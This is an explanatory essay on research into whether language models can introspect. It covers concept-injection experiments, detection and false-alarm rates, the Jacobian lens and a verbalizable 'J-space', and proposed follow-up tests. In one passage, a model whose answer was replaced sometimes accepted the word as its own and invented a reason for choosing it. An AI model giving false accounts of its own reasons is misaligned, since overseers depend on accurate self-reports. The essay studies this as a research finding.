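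Lindsey tried this with 50 randomly chosen words on nine Claude models. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes before using the word, and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, succeeded about 20 percent of the time when the concept was placed at a strength of 2 in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Claude Opus 4 also did well. The other seven did worse, and the more capable models among them weren't consistently better.

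In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. This is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, far below the 20 percent detection rate. The detection rate is somewhat inflated, though, because Lindsey found the best layer and strength by trying many.

Models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, raised many false alarms and showed no net ability to detect injections. Some variants trained not to refuse requests also raised many false alarms. So the ability seems to depend on later training, though Lindsey can't say which part of it matters.

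Most trials failed. The model usually missed a weak injection, while a strong one dominated its reply. With the vector for "vegetables", for example, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes the concept affected the answer even as the model denied detecting it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

### Why the model has to notice first

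A bread vector makes a model more likely to mention bread, whatever it is discussing. The model could then read its own words, notice the odd mentions of bread and conclude that somebody had interfered with it, as could anyone else reading the reply. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. Lindsey doesn't count cases like this as introspection.

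His definition has four requirements, three of which are that the report be accurate, grounded and internal. A report is grounded if a different state would have led to a different report. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer may fail this requirement, because it could be repeating what it learned in training. A report is internal if the state's influence on it does not pass through text the model has already written. This is close to the privileged access that Song, Lederman and colleagues require.

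Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It starts with "I am thinking about", as almost any reply would, and the next word is "love". The sentence is accurate, and the state caused it, but the model may not have represented anything about its own state before finishing the sentence.

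The yes-or-no question is meant to test this last requirement, because the bread vector makes the model more likely to say "bread" but has no obvious connection with "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts an argument that this makes detection the strongest existing test of whether a report merely bypasses awareness. Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence is still indirect, because he did not find the representation itself.

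He did check two less interesting explanations for a yes. To test whether the vector made the model agree with anything, he injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often. The vector might also lead the model to plan a reply that mentions bread, with "yes" as the easiest way to introduce it. So he changed the instructions to let a model that detected nothing talk about any concept. Claude Opus 4.1 still detected 18 percent of injections in 50 trials.

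However, the results depend heavily on the wording of the question. When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent. Only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

### Words put in the model's mouth

In another experiment, Lindsey didn't mention injection to the model. He showed it a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually answered that it was an accident.

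He repeated this after injecting the concept of bread into the activations for the original sentence. The model then accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. This happened only when the injected concept matched the word and the injection came before it. Adding the bread vector later, during the question about whether the model had meant the word, did not have this effect.

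The model therefore seems to compare the word with something it computed earlier, rather than only judging whether "bread" suits the sentence. This may be the most natural of the experiments, since telling one's own words from someone else's is useful in ordinary conversation. But the invented reasons show that a model can have some access to what it was about to say and still give a false account of its reasons, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers knew which stockings they had chosen but not why.

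This effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway through the network. The layer two-thirds of the way through, which worked best for noticing injections, had no effect. Lindsey takes this as a sign of several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to introspect.

He also tested whether an injection just acts like an extra word in the prompt. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models did both well above chance, so they could keep the concept separate from the text. In a fourth experiment, he told models to think about aquariums while writing a sentence about something else. Their activations moved closer to the aquarium vector than when he told them not to think about aquariums. This result shows some control over an internal state, but the task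 doesn't require the model to report that state.

### Noticing without knowing what

The Claude models' parameters are private, so outsiders can't repeat the work on them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, instead tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives the range of their results across layers, as percentages of coherent replies. It also includes results from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* for a smaller Qwen model that Rivera and Africa trained to detect injections.

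| Model | Said yes to an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6 to 53.9 | 1.3 to 13.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3 to 31.7 | 0.7 to 12.9 | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained to detect injections | 95.5 | 71.2 | 0 percent |

The lowest detection rates are weak evidence that the models noticed the injections, because zero false alarms in 30 trials would not be surprising even if the true false-alarm rate were nearly 10 percent. The highest detection rates are well above 10 percent. At the layers with those rates, both models reported an injection far more often than they named the injected concept.

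When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 percent of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21 percent. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant and concrete words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Claude models have similar defaults. When one variant of Claude Opus 4 raised false alarms, it most often claimed to detect an apple or an elephant.

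Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance but not its content. They attribute correct answers to the injected vector, which still makes the concept's word more likely. The wrong guesses alone can't establish this, because a model that sometimes identified the concept and otherwise detected only a disturbance would also guess "apple" when it failed.

Their other experiments provide better evidence. In one, they replaced the model's "Ok" after the instructions with the injected word itself, such as "Bread". At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6 to 24 percent, while the largest increase in detection was from 23 to 34 percent. Seeing the word helped the model name the concept much more than it helped the model notice the injection. In another experiment, they stopped the injection before the reply began, and correct naming fell sharply, as expected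 if naming depends on the injection continuing.

They also tested whether injection makes a model say yes to strange questions about its situation. They found little bias on simple questions with obvious answers. But at many layers, the model said yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. At those layers, there is no reason to think the model was reporting on its own state.

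At the layers where the two rates differed most, the bias was weaker but still considerable. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it could feel it had hands, and it said yes 16 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injection more often than either, so some detection probably remains after allowing for the bias. But the 53.9 percent in the table, also from layer 30, must overstate how often Qwen detects an injection.

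The middle layers can also carry a signal of the injection that doesn't show in the model's answer. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which the models answered no. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but they fell again in the last layers. Injection lowered those odds on questions where the answer was obviously no, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the rise.

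*Latent Introspection* (2026) separates the injection from the reply more fully. It tests whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can detect an earlier injection, and the model writes no tokens while the injection is active. The model therefore can't detect a cat vector by reading a mention of cats that the vector caused it to write.

Even accurate detection may not amount to introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* asks whether the model represents its own state or only reacts to an irregularity and reports it. A proofreader can sense that a sentence is wrong without thinking about their own mind. In the same way, activations that don't fit the context could trigger the answer "yes" without the model representing them as its own. The paper also warns that training like Rivera and Africa's may install a mechanism for this one task, so their 95.5 percent doesn't show what the model could do before that training.

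### The part of the activations a model can put into words

Lindsey treated a concept as one vector. In July 2026, a group at Anthropic led by Wes Gurnee published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It splits a concept's vector into a part the model can readily put into words and a part it can't. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

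To find the first part, the researchers measured how a tiny change in an activation affects what the model says at that position or later. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. For one layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is an activation at that layer and h_final is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position. The average runs over a thousand ordinary texts. Multiplying an activation by J, and then applying the model's usual conversion from vectors to tokens, gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say.

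In a question about legs, the concept of a spider pushes the model towards "8". It doesn't do this in most other texts, so averaging leaves mainly its tendency to produce the word "spider". The logit lens omits J and works less well in earlier layers. The researchers call their version the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and the part of the activations it picks out the J-space.

Changing the J-space changes what the model reports. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. Replacing the soccer direction with the rugby direction made the model say "Rugby".

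They then split the vectors of whole concepts into a J-space part, which accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of a typical vector's variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5 percent. Those 5 percent disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

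They also injected single J-lens vectors in a version of Lindsey's experiment, but only while the model read the user's message. In one example, the model named "lightning" where its reply identified the thought, and nowhere else. It named the concept correctly in most trials, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that naming depends on continued injection during the reply. But the reply already contained a claim to have detected something, so the experiment tested naming, not noticing. The researchers had also chosen vectors for their tendency to produce words, which may have made naming unusually easy.

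The J-space matters for reasoning as well as for reports. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to identify the animal as a spider without writing the word. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked for 70 percent of 50 similar questions. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, over a wide enough range of layers, reduced the model's accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected its judgements of a text's sentiment. The removal hurt performance on maths problems less if the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held what the J-space otherwise would.

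Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space could change the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. A language of thought requires representations that each serve many inferences in this way. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and they worked poorly for numbers.

The J-lens also doesn't show whether the representations combine into propositions. As the researchers point out, it lists the active words but not how they fit together. A list containing "cup", "plate" and "left" would be the same whichever object was on the left.

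The work borrows its idea of a workspace from theories of consciousness, and Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on it. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory that inspired much of the work. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the work was still changing during their discussions with Lindsey, partly because of their questions. The Anthropic paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Its main results come from private models, though the explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one.

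### What stays outside

The J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations, and the model could use much of what lay outside it. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

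The length of a line is a more useful example, because Claude 3.5 Haiku holds it on a curve that seems to be analog. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a passage with line breaks in the right places, the J-lens showed almost no numbers. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model answered "46". The same swap changed its answer to "65". When the model had to give only the first letter of the number, the swap also changed its answer, from "F" to "S".

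So a model can keep track of a quantity without words and convert it into words when a question requires it. This is encouraging for the accuracy of its reports, but the answer "46" gives only the length, not the format in which the model represents it. The researchers changed only the number words. To show that the number came from the curve, they would have to move the model's activations along the curve and see whether the reported length changed.

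Another experiment suggests that some of the detail in a graded state may disappear before the model can report it. The researchers mixed the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as one about a place someone's sister wanted to visit. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they jumped to one country or the other. This makes sense for countries, since a blend of France and China isn't a real place. Trying the same thing with line lengths would be more informative, because they do have values in between.

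### States without names

Nearly all of the injected concepts had names, because the researchers started from words. Lindsey came closest to injecting a state without a name when he used random vectors. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed them in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were much larger than the concept vectors that worked best. He also injected concept vectors with their signs reversed. At a suitable strength, the model noticed these about as often as ordinary ones. In both cases it named things like a mirror, water or Pennsylvania, with no discernible pattern. It probably made these answers up, though nobody knows what a random vector represents in a model.

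These trials suggest that a model can notice a state that has no name. They don't show that it can describe such a state. A random vector is also a poor substitute for a spatial layout, which has parts and distances. Neither Lindsey nor Lederman and Mahowald injected a layout and asked about it. Lindsey suggests injecting representations of whole propositions as a next step. For example, researchers could inject "the cup is left of the plate" in one trial and the reverse in another, and ask the model which was injected.

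Strength would be a simpler place to start, because a model can't infer it from the concept's name. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) scales every concept vector to the same length before multiplying it by the strength, so a strength of 4 is an equally large disturbance for bread and for justice. A model that could reliably say which of two such injections was stronger would be reporting a graded feature of its own state.

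The J-lens can't settle whether models have reportable states that aren't verbal, because it finds only directions that lead to words. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange", along with "imagine" and "imagery". This doesn't establish that the model was picturing an orange, because the lens would have returned words whether or not it was, and a model told to concentrate on fruit might well represent the word "imagery" without having any imagery.

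The Anthropic researchers accept that they may have found only the verbal part of a larger workspace. They suggest that words may be privileged because most language models produce only words, and predict that models which also generate images could develop a visual part. Researchers looking for one would need a version of the lens that also measures effects on the images a model generates.

Another problem is that asking a model about the format of its reasoning may change that format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost no numbers in its J-space while it was only breaking lines, and asking about the length put them there. If it then said it had been counting in numbers, the report might match its state after the question but not before. To control for this, an experimenter could have the model break lines in one set of trials and silently work out the first letter of the count in another, and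 ask only afterwards whether it had used a number. A model with access to its earlier format should give different answers in the two cases.
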